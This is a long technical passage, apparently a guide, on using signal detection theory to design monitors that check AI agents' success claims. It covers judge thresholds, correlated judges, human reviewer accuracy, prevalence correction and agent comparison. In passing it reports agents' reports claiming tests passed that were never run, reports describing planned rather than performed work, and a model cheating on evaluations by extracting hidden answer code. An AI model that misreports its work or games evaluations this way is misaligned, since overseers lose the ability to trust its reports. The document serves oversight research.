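| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 1.12 |

When most examples were accepted answers, the acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points. The criterion moved by about one standard deviation, while d′ stayed within the range of the other sets. In the other dataset, the acceptance rate rose by about 20 points, and discrimination again did not improve. When most examples were rejected answers, the rejection rate did not rise by a similar amount.

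Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance strengthen that lean, while examples of rejection first have to overcome it. They couldn't test this directly because they didn't record the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types. Tests with a single example do suggest that the labels matter, since accepted examples gave acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher than rejected ones.

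The study tested one judge, with only one set of examples for each unbalanced ratio, so the size of the effect may not carry over to success monitors. But developers still face this risk if the examples in a monitor's prompt are mostly good runs. The simplest precaution is to balance the examples, try several sets, and then choose the threshold on labelled claims using the final prompt.

### Lenient validators and the four-vote veto

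*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as validators of feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback (53.5%) but the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback (83.8%).

Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent advantage as a validator comes from a difference in threshold. In the table, invalid feedback is the signal, and the costs and base rate are again those from the worked example.

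| Validator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 96% of valid feedback, rejects 25% of invalid | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.21 | $5.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.45 | $3.85 |
| Veto by 4 of the 14 validators | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.10 | $4.80 |

The lenient validator and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same d′, and either would cost about $3.23 per claim with its best threshold. As used in the study, the lenient validator would cost more than reviewing everything ($4.65). It would still be more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (91% compared with 82%), because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

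Jain and colleagues then combined the validators' verdicts. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 validators objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They chose four votes because it gave the best estimates of how often each feedback-writing model was right. The largest error in these estimates was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Choosing this threshold required human labels, and the best threshold could be different for another task.

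The best number of objections to require also depends on the purpose. At the costs in the example, the four-vote veto would be slightly more expensive than reviewing everything, so an operator should require fewer objections. Requiring only one would catch about 74% of invalid feedback, because all 14 validators missed the other 26%. It would flag at most 42% of valid feedback, because all 14 accepted the other 58%. This rule would cost no more than about $3.68, even though its d′ may be lower than the four-vote veto's.

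Missing votes can also move the threshold. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. The majority rule required eight votes in favour, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. Recovering most of the missing votes reduced the rule's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8. The veto rule counted only objections, so its error hardly changed. An operator should therefore decide in advance whether an unreadable verdict counts as a flag or a pass, and test the monitor with that rule.

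### Why correlated judges add little

Adding judges can improve discrimination as well as move the threshold, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose an operator averages the scores of K judges with the same d′, and the noise in any two judges' scores has a correlation of ρ. The average has a discriminability of

d′ × √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

The fraction under the square root is the effective number of independent judges. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the operator adds. The table shows what five judges achieve if each has a d′ of 1.2, using the best threshold and the worked example's costs and base rate. Using a single judge costs $3.00 per claim.

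| Correlation | Effective judges | d′ of the average | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.7 | $0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | $2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | $2.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.2 | $2.96 |

Real correlations can be very high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports results from sampling several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These correlations are based on whether each verdict was right or wrong, not on scores, so they correspond only loosely to the rows of the table.

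Because that model was right less than half the time, even independent votes wouldn't have helped it. But voting generally had little effect. Predictions of these juries' accuracy on LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 points when they included the measured correlation.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Yang, Hou and Yang found that mixed juries were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. Weighting the votes differently couldn't supply the information the panel lacked.

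Checking the database or files may improve a success monitor more than adding a second judge that reads the same transcript, even one from another company. To measure the benefit of a second monitor, the operator can run both on the same labelled claims and count the false completions each catches that the other misses, along with the extra false alarms from using both.

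## Planning the human review that follows a flag

When a person checks each flagged claim, the monitor and the reviewer form one detector with two stages. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to this arrangement in factories, cockpits and power plants, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator. The pair catches a false completion only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer then confirms it. If their errors are independent,

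overall sensitivity = Seₘ × Seᵣ and overall false alarm rate = Fₘ × Fᵣ,

where m stands for the monitor, r for the reviewer and F for a false alarm rate.

In the earlier example, the monitor flags 56 of 70 false completions and 93 of 930 true ones. A reviewer who recognises 80% of false completions and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones would confirm about 45 of the 56 and 9 of the 93. Review lowers overall sensitivity from 80% to 64%, but 83% of the confirmed flags are correct, compared with 38% of the raw flags.

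If the same confident reports mislead both stages, the product formula underestimates their combined sensitivity. Suppose half of the false completions are obvious and both stages always catch them, while the other half come with a convincing report and each stage catches 60%. Each stage has a sensitivity of 80%, so the formula predicts that together they catch 64%. They actually catch 68%, because the monitor has already passed many of the claims that would have fooled the reviewer. All the false claims that the monitor passed have convincing reports, so a reviewer who audits the passed claims catches 60% of the false ones instead of 80%. However, overall sensitivity falls below the estimate if the operator measured the reviewer on obvious failures and the flagged claims are more convincing.

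### How well people check agents' work

A reviewer sensitivity of 80% is probably optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

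In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only reran the example or asked the agent to look again. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check.

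In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to reviewing completion claims. Twelve employees of a technology company judged a web agent's finished runs, half of which were wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per run. They used either the ordinary record of the agent's steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

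The published accuracy and confidence figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new display reduced the average time from 233 to 221 seconds, and participants wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two before. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

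Both studies are small, and the results depend heavily on the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### Fitting the flags into the available hours

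Suppose an operator receives 1,000 claims a day, 70 of them false, and has ten hours of reviewing time. At four minutes each, about the average in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, reviewers can check 150 claims. The operator can therefore flag 15% of claims, and can find the threshold that does so with the formula used earlier to compare monitors at a fixed flag rate. The table shows the results for the earlier monitor, which has a d′ of 2.12.

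| Minutes per review | Claims reviewed | False completions among them | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewer sensitivity needed to find 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 56 | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 100 | 49 | 49% | 61% |
| 10 | 60 | 39 | 64% | 78% |
| 20 | 30 | 24 | 81% | Impossible |

Lengthening each review from four to ten minutes reduces the number of reviews by 60% but the number of false completions reviewed by only about 30%, because the claims that are no longer reviewed are mostly false alarms. The longer reviews are worthwhile if they raise the reviewer's sensitivity from 54% to more than 78%.

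Nobody knows whether reviewers would catch more defects if they worked more slowly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, and people who noticed something odd had a reason to continue. An operator can test the effect directly by having reviewers judge cases with known answers at a slower and a faster pace.

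The cost rule still applies when review capacity is limited, because it may call for fewer flags than reviewers could handle. The earlier threshold of 5% holds only if reviewers catch every flagged false completion. If they catch only 54%, a $5 review of a claim with probability q of being false saves an expected q × 0.54 × $100, so the review is worth doing only when q exceeds about 9%.

Because the number of flags varies from day to day, an average of 150 flags with capacity for 150 reviews would overflow the queue on nearly half of all days. An average of about 130 would keep the queue within capacity on more than 95% of days if the claims are independent. On the remaining days, reviewing the most suspect claims first reduces the harm from overflow.

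### False alarms and silent monitors

The calculation treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, but people adapt to the monitor. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, how people respond when a warning sounds, from reliance, how they respond when it doesn't. A reviewer who dismisses flags after many false alarms has low compliance, and one who never opens a passed claim has high reliance. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports an experiment in which people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid.

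At 150 reviews a day, 63% of flags from the monitor above are false alarms. That is above the 50% at which operators lost faith in a device in the studies Axelsson cited, so compliance could become a problem. At 60 reviews a day, the share falls to 36%. A stricter threshold might therefore improve the reviewer's work as well as save time, although the table doesn't account for that improvement.

People can also trust a weak monitor too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic alerts, estimates that an aid may stop helping when its reliability falls below about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. People may keep following such an aid even when they would do better without it. Several of the success monitors described above have a d′ below 1.35.

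People can also make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received an aid's yes-or-no judgment and its certainty. Even when the aid's d′ was 3, their performance with it was close to that of the least efficient ways of combining its judgments with their own. Pairs of people cooperated much more efficiently. An operator therefore has to measure a team's performance rather than calculate it from the d′ of its members.

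Reliance is harder to observe than compliance because reviewers have nothing to respond to when the monitor raises no flag. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied pilots' dependence on automation by measuring where they looked. For agent reviews, the closest equivalent is a log of which records reviewers open, especially for claims that the monitor passed.

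A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11, from six people, when a correctly completed task came in between. Overall, participants did no better after seeing a visible failure (40%) than before (39%).

### When false completions are rare

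People also tend to miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the effect but showed that it could depend on how people gave their answers. Twenty people searched for tools among pictures of other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

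| Share of displays with a tool | Miss rate, no corrections | Miss rate, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses came from people who had noticed the tool but pressed a key too hastily. Among people who could correct their answers, the remaining differences in miss rates were not statistically significant. Letting reviewers reopen a verdict is an easy precaution, but they spend minutes on each claim, so their errors are less likely to come from pressing a key too soon.

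The strongest evidence from professional work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, keeping the cancer rate at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory.

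These rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. The d′ values are 1.4 and 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. So the radiologists probably needed more evidence to report cancer when it was rare. But the settings also differed in other ways, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that their answers wouldn't affect patients.

Other radiology studies found no effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues cite work by Gur and others in which AUROC didn't change with prevalence. However, a later analysis of the same data found changes in confidence ratings that suggested a shift in the criterion, which AUROC doesn't measure. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read 30 chest images twice after hearing different figures for how many were abnormal. Their ROC results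 showed no significant effect, but the figures ranged from 30% to 73%, so nobody expected abnormalities to be rare.

A success monitor partly solves this problem by raising the share of false completions among the claims that reviewers see. In the example, that share is 37%, compared with 7% among all claims. Rarity is a greater concern in the telecom tasks, where only 3% of flags would be correct, and in audits of passed claims, of which 1.6% are false.

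Some kinds of false completion can be rare even when false completions in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game about airport screening. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who mostly see missing refunds might similarly fail to notice that an agent cancelled the wrong person's booking.

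The laboratory evidence gives good reason to expect reviewers to confirm fewer doubtful flags when most flags are false, but it can't supply a miss rate for the two-stage calculation because the tasks differ. Fleck and Mitroff's observers took less than three seconds per display and looked for an object they would recognise, whereas a reviewer of an agent's run has to work out what might be wrong, find the relevant record and interpret it. Some causes of misses may still be the same. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which could also happen during a long review shift.

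Attempts to help people detect rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial targets didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

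A second reviewer helps if the first one's misses are random. Two independent reviewers who each catch 54% of false completions would together catch 79%, but if both always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people's misses are almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, but that when targets are hard to see, people miss more of them every time they look. Drawing attention to those targets reduced the repeated misses somewhat. For subtle false completions, pointing the reviewer to the relevant record may therefore help more than a second reading of the same transcript.

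### What the reviewer should see

The agent's closing report is a poor guide to which records to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, its average F1 score was 0.20.

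A summary has to leave things out, so a report that mentions only a small share of the agent's actions isn't necessarily misleading. That share doesn't help identify bad runs either, since the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. When the agent's actions differed from its original plan, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actions, so a report can look orderly because it describes work the agent planned but didn't do.

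About a third of the claims concerned outcomes. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches of the test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it and marking claims without one. Yang and colleagues recommend similar checks, including whether the evidence comes from the version the agent delivered, since a passing test on an earlier version is weak evidence about the final code.

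The reviewer could see the user's request first, then each requirement with the relevant database entry, file or test result. Requirements without evidence should stand out. The display should also list assumptions that affect the answer. In an early session of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research, a web agent compared the costs of aquarium tickets and annual passes. When it couldn't find the youth price, it often estimated one, and only half of the affected participants noticed.

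An orderly account of the agent's steps can persuade reviewers even when the result is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also compared three types of summary of agent runs. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though each type covered different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable.

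In the later experiment with the new display, the requirements list showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. These ticks may have contributed to participants' false confidence. A tick should therefore depend on a check of the environment, and reviewers should be able to open the result of that check.

A language model isn't a safe substitute for a human reviewer in deciding whether the log supports each claim. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's validation sample, a model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had judged unsupported. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't resolve, so the error rate may be lower for other claims. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find important choices that the agent didn't mention and locate evidence for the user to inspect, which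 would leave the final judgment to the reviewer.

Reviewers, like annotators, should record a first verdict before they see the monitor's reasoning, because it may sway them.

The operator can estimate the reviewer's error rates by inserting known cases into the normal queue, as Evans and colleagues suggest for auditing radiologists. If the reviewer's true sensitivity is 54%, an estimate from 100 known false completions would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Inserting two a day would take 50 working days and use less than 2% of the 150 daily reviews. The operator also needs known true completions to measure false alarms. The inserted cases should resemble real flagged ones, because obvious failures would make the reviewer seem more accurate than they are.

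## Using verdicts to measure, compare and select agents

Developers also add up a monitor's verdicts to measure how often an agent succeeds, to compare two agents or to pick one of several attempts. But the share of runs that a monitor passes is not the success rate, because it includes the misses and leaves out the false alarms. If s is the true success rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity,

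pass rate = s × Sp + (1 − s)(1 − Se).

The table applies this to the earlier monitor, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

| True success rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 93% | 85% |

The monitor overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong agents. Its false passes and false failures cancel only when an agent's true success rate, s, equals (1 − Se)/(2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the monitor's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. That rate is 67% here.

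### Correcting the flag rate

If π is the base rate of false completions, the monitor's flag rate is πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp), which simplifies to πJ + 1 − Sp, where J is Youden's J. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening results. If the earlier monitor flags 15.6% of claims, the estimate is (0.156 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 8%.

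The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because most flags are false alarms when false completions are rare. If the monitor's specificity is really 0.88, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 5.3%. The same error in sensitivity has much less effect, since a sensitivity of 0.78 would give a base rate of 8.2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the monitor judges n claims, and reviewers have separately measured its error rates on m₁ false completions and m₀ true ones. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

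[f(1 − f)/n + π²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²,

where f is the flag rate. With 1,000 claims and 100 labelled completions of each kind, the margin of error is 8.4 percentage points on either side of 8%. The full method also adjusts for small samples and cuts off impossible values, which gives an interval from 0 to about 15%. Judging more claims would barely narrow it, because the uncertainty about specificity contributes more than four-fifths of the variance.

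Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the labels unequally. For this monitor, their rule assigns about 41 of the 200 labels to false completions and 159 to true ones, which reduces the margin to 7.1 points.

The operator would still get a smaller margin of error, 3.8 points, by labeling 200 randomly chosen claims and ignoring the monitor. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats labels alone, assuming the monitor can judge unlimited claims for free. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 94% for both. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

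### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources of evidence without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers label a random sample of claims, and the monitor judges every claim. The estimated share of false claims is the flag rate among the unlabelled claims, plus the share of labelled claims that are false, minus the share of labelled claims that the monitor flagged.

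Suppose that, of the labelled claims, 7.5% are false and the monitor flagged 15%. If it flags 15.6% of the unlabelled claims, the estimated rate of false claims is 15.6 + 7.5 − 15, or 8.1%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the monitor less influence when its verdicts are noisy:

π = share false in the sample + λ × (flag rate outside the sample − flag rate in the sample).

The weight λ minimises the variance of the estimate. In this example λ is about 0.33, which gives an estimate of 7.7%. If the monitor is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the labels.

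The table compares the methods when reviewers label 200 random claims and the monitor judges another 1,000, at a true base rate of 8%.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 points |

Only PPI++ improves on the labels alone, and the improvement is worth about 60 extra labels.

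*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on votes between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

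The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels. For that many labels alone, the usual formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled claims come from a population with a different base rate. Suppose the operator reuses a test set in which half the claims are false and the monitor flags 45%. Prediction-powered inference would then add 5 points to the current flag rate and estimate 20.6% instead of 8%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 8% if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a fresh random sample, and Rogan–Gladen is better when they are older or come from a deliberately balanced test set.

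### Comparing two agents

If a monitor has the same error rates on two agents, the difference between their flag rates is J times the difference between their base rates. If the base rates are 12% and 7%, the earlier monitor flags 18.4% and 14.9% of the agents' claims, so the true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3.5 in the flag rates.

This shrinkage reduces precision but doesn't change which agent looks better. Detecting the rise from 7% to 14% takes about 300 human labels per version, but would take about 930 of the monitor's verdicts, which are probably cheaper.

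A monitor can rank agents incorrectly when its error rates differ between them. Suppose the agent with the 12% base rate writes tidier reports, so the monitor catches only 50% of its false completions and flags 5% of its true ones. The monitor then flags 10.4% of its claims, compared with 14.9% for the better agent, which reverses the ranking. Correcting both flag rates with the error rates measured on the better agent widens this gap, giving estimates of 0.6% for the worse agent and 7% for the better one.

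Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. In terms of false completions, using agent B's calibration for agent A biases A's estimated base rate by

[π(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π)(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B,

where π is A's base rate. The division by J, which restores the true gap when the error rates match, also enlarges any mismatch.

Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was in fact more accurate, and the table shows its estimated lead in percentage points.

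| Method | Gemma 3's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's calibration for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate calibrations | −6.6 | −64.1 to 34.6 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | 13.7 | 4.2 to 22.4 |

Using the same calibration for both models almost doubled the worse model's apparent lead. Calibrating each model separately avoided false confidence but gave a useless interval. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead but overestimated its lead.

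Most of the difference in J came from false alarms. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's. It assessed whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, was sound enough to reach the correct option, but the label depended only on the option chosen. Rejecting a correct answer for weak reasoning would therefore count as a false alarm, which may explain part of the gap.

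A check for different error rates can miss a difference large enough to distort the comparison between agents. On the mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6. For the earlier monitor, detecting a drop in specificity from 0.90 to 0.88 would take about 3,800 labelled true completions from each agent, yet that drop is enough to change an estimate from 5.3% to 8%.

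### When error rates carry over to a new agent

The same monitor and prompt can have different error rates if the agent or its tasks change. Medical tests have a similar problem, often called the spectrum effect. A test usually detects a larger share of advanced cases than of early ones, so its sensitivity in a hospital may not apply to screening people without symptoms. Blatant false completions are like advanced cases, and if a new agent produces fewer of them, the monitor may miss a larger share of that agent's false completions.

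Several experiments suggest that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used problems that every model got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the gap.

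Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early error and then reason consistently from it. Suppose an operator measured a monitor's sensitivity as 68% on an old agent, but it is 17% on a new one, and the false alarm rate is 10% for both. If the operator used the old sensitivity for the new agent, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be about an eighth of the true base rate.

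Task difficulty mostly affected the false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct solutions that differ from their own wrong ones. A monitor calibrated on easy tasks may therefore raise more false alarms when the agent works on harder ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar pattern with unit tests on two coding benchmarks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Wrong programs passed the tests more often when they came from more accurate models. Iyengar repeated the analysis with stricter reference tests in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

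The problem may be easier to fix for monitors that give a score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers for quality, on mathematical answers from two Llama models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The pattern disappeared, with 9 of the 19 still passing more of the stronger model's errors. The reward models had given the stronger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. This is a shift in the criterion, so moving the threshold corrects it.

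Part of the effect in Zhou and colleagues' study may also be a criterion shift, because their judges accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct answers. But a criterion shift alone can't easily explain why the share of incorrect solutions that Qwen2.5-72B rejected fell from 68% to 17%. If it rejected 15% of the weaker model's correct solutions, its d′ would be unchanged only if it rejected fewer than 1% of the stronger model's correct solutions.

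These studies used short problems with known answers, and none tested a monitor that could inspect an agent's environment. They still give good reason to label a fresh sample whenever the agent changes. An operator who can label only a few of the new agent's claims should choose them at random and use PPI++, which doesn't rely on the old error rates.

### How much the choice of judge changes a benchmark result

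Rosset and colleagues used each benchmark's own judge and their Universal Verifier to score runs by two web agents. The table shows the percentage of runs that each of these evaluators accepted as successful.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, own judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6 | 37.9 | 90.6 | 71.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2 | 15.8 | 62.0 | 48.6 |
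| WebTailBench | 39.6 | 23.2 | 62.5 | 39.9 |

On WebVoyager, GPT-5 leads Fara-7B by 16 points under the benchmark's judge and by 33 under the Universal Verifier. On WebTailBench, however, its lead is 23 points under the benchmark's judge and 17 under the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier is right, all three benchmark judges caught a smaller share of GPT-5's failures than of Fara-7B's. On WebTailBench, for instance, the benchmark's judge caught 51% of GPT-5's failures and 75% of Fara-7B's.

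The Universal Verifier's own figures need correction too. It flagged 29% of GPT-5's WebVoyager runs as failures, which is lower than its 32% false alarm rate on the internal Fara-7B runs. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

One explanation is that the verifier raises fewer false alarms on GPT-5 or on WebVoyager's tasks. Another is that the 32%, estimated from about 81 successful runs, is too high by chance. If the true rate were about 23%, the lower end of the 95% interval, GPT-5's corrected success rate would be 92%, close to the benchmark judge's 90.6%. The two judges therefore disagree widely, but these data don't establish that 71.0% is closer to the true success rate.

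How success is defined can matter even more. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
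|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Discarding these runs left no data for several long tasks that strongly influence the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Statistical correction can't determine which one to use, because they measure different things about the same runs. The first figure also depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating it misses still counts as success.

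### Retrying until the monitor passes a result

Monitors can also be used to select results. The agent tries a task repeatedly, and the user receives the first attempt that the monitor passes. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed, that the agent always claims success, and that the earlier monitor checks each claim. Of all attempts, the monitor correctly passes 4.5% and wrongly passes 19%, so only 4.5/23.5, or 19%, of passed attempts are true completions.

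More attempts can't raise that share. If g is the chance that an attempt passes, Iyengar's formula for the chance of delivering a true completion within N attempts is

(s × Sp / g) × (1 − (1 − g)ᴺ).

| Maximum attempts | At least one attempt succeeds | User receives a true completion | User receives a false completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 19% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 75% |
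| 20 | 64% | 19% | 80% |

Within twenty attempts, the agent usually succeeds at least once, but the monitor usually passes a false completion first. Most delivered results would be true only if the monitor's sensitivity exceeded 95%. At its current sensitivity, delivering a passed result is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true completion is more than four times the harm of a false one.

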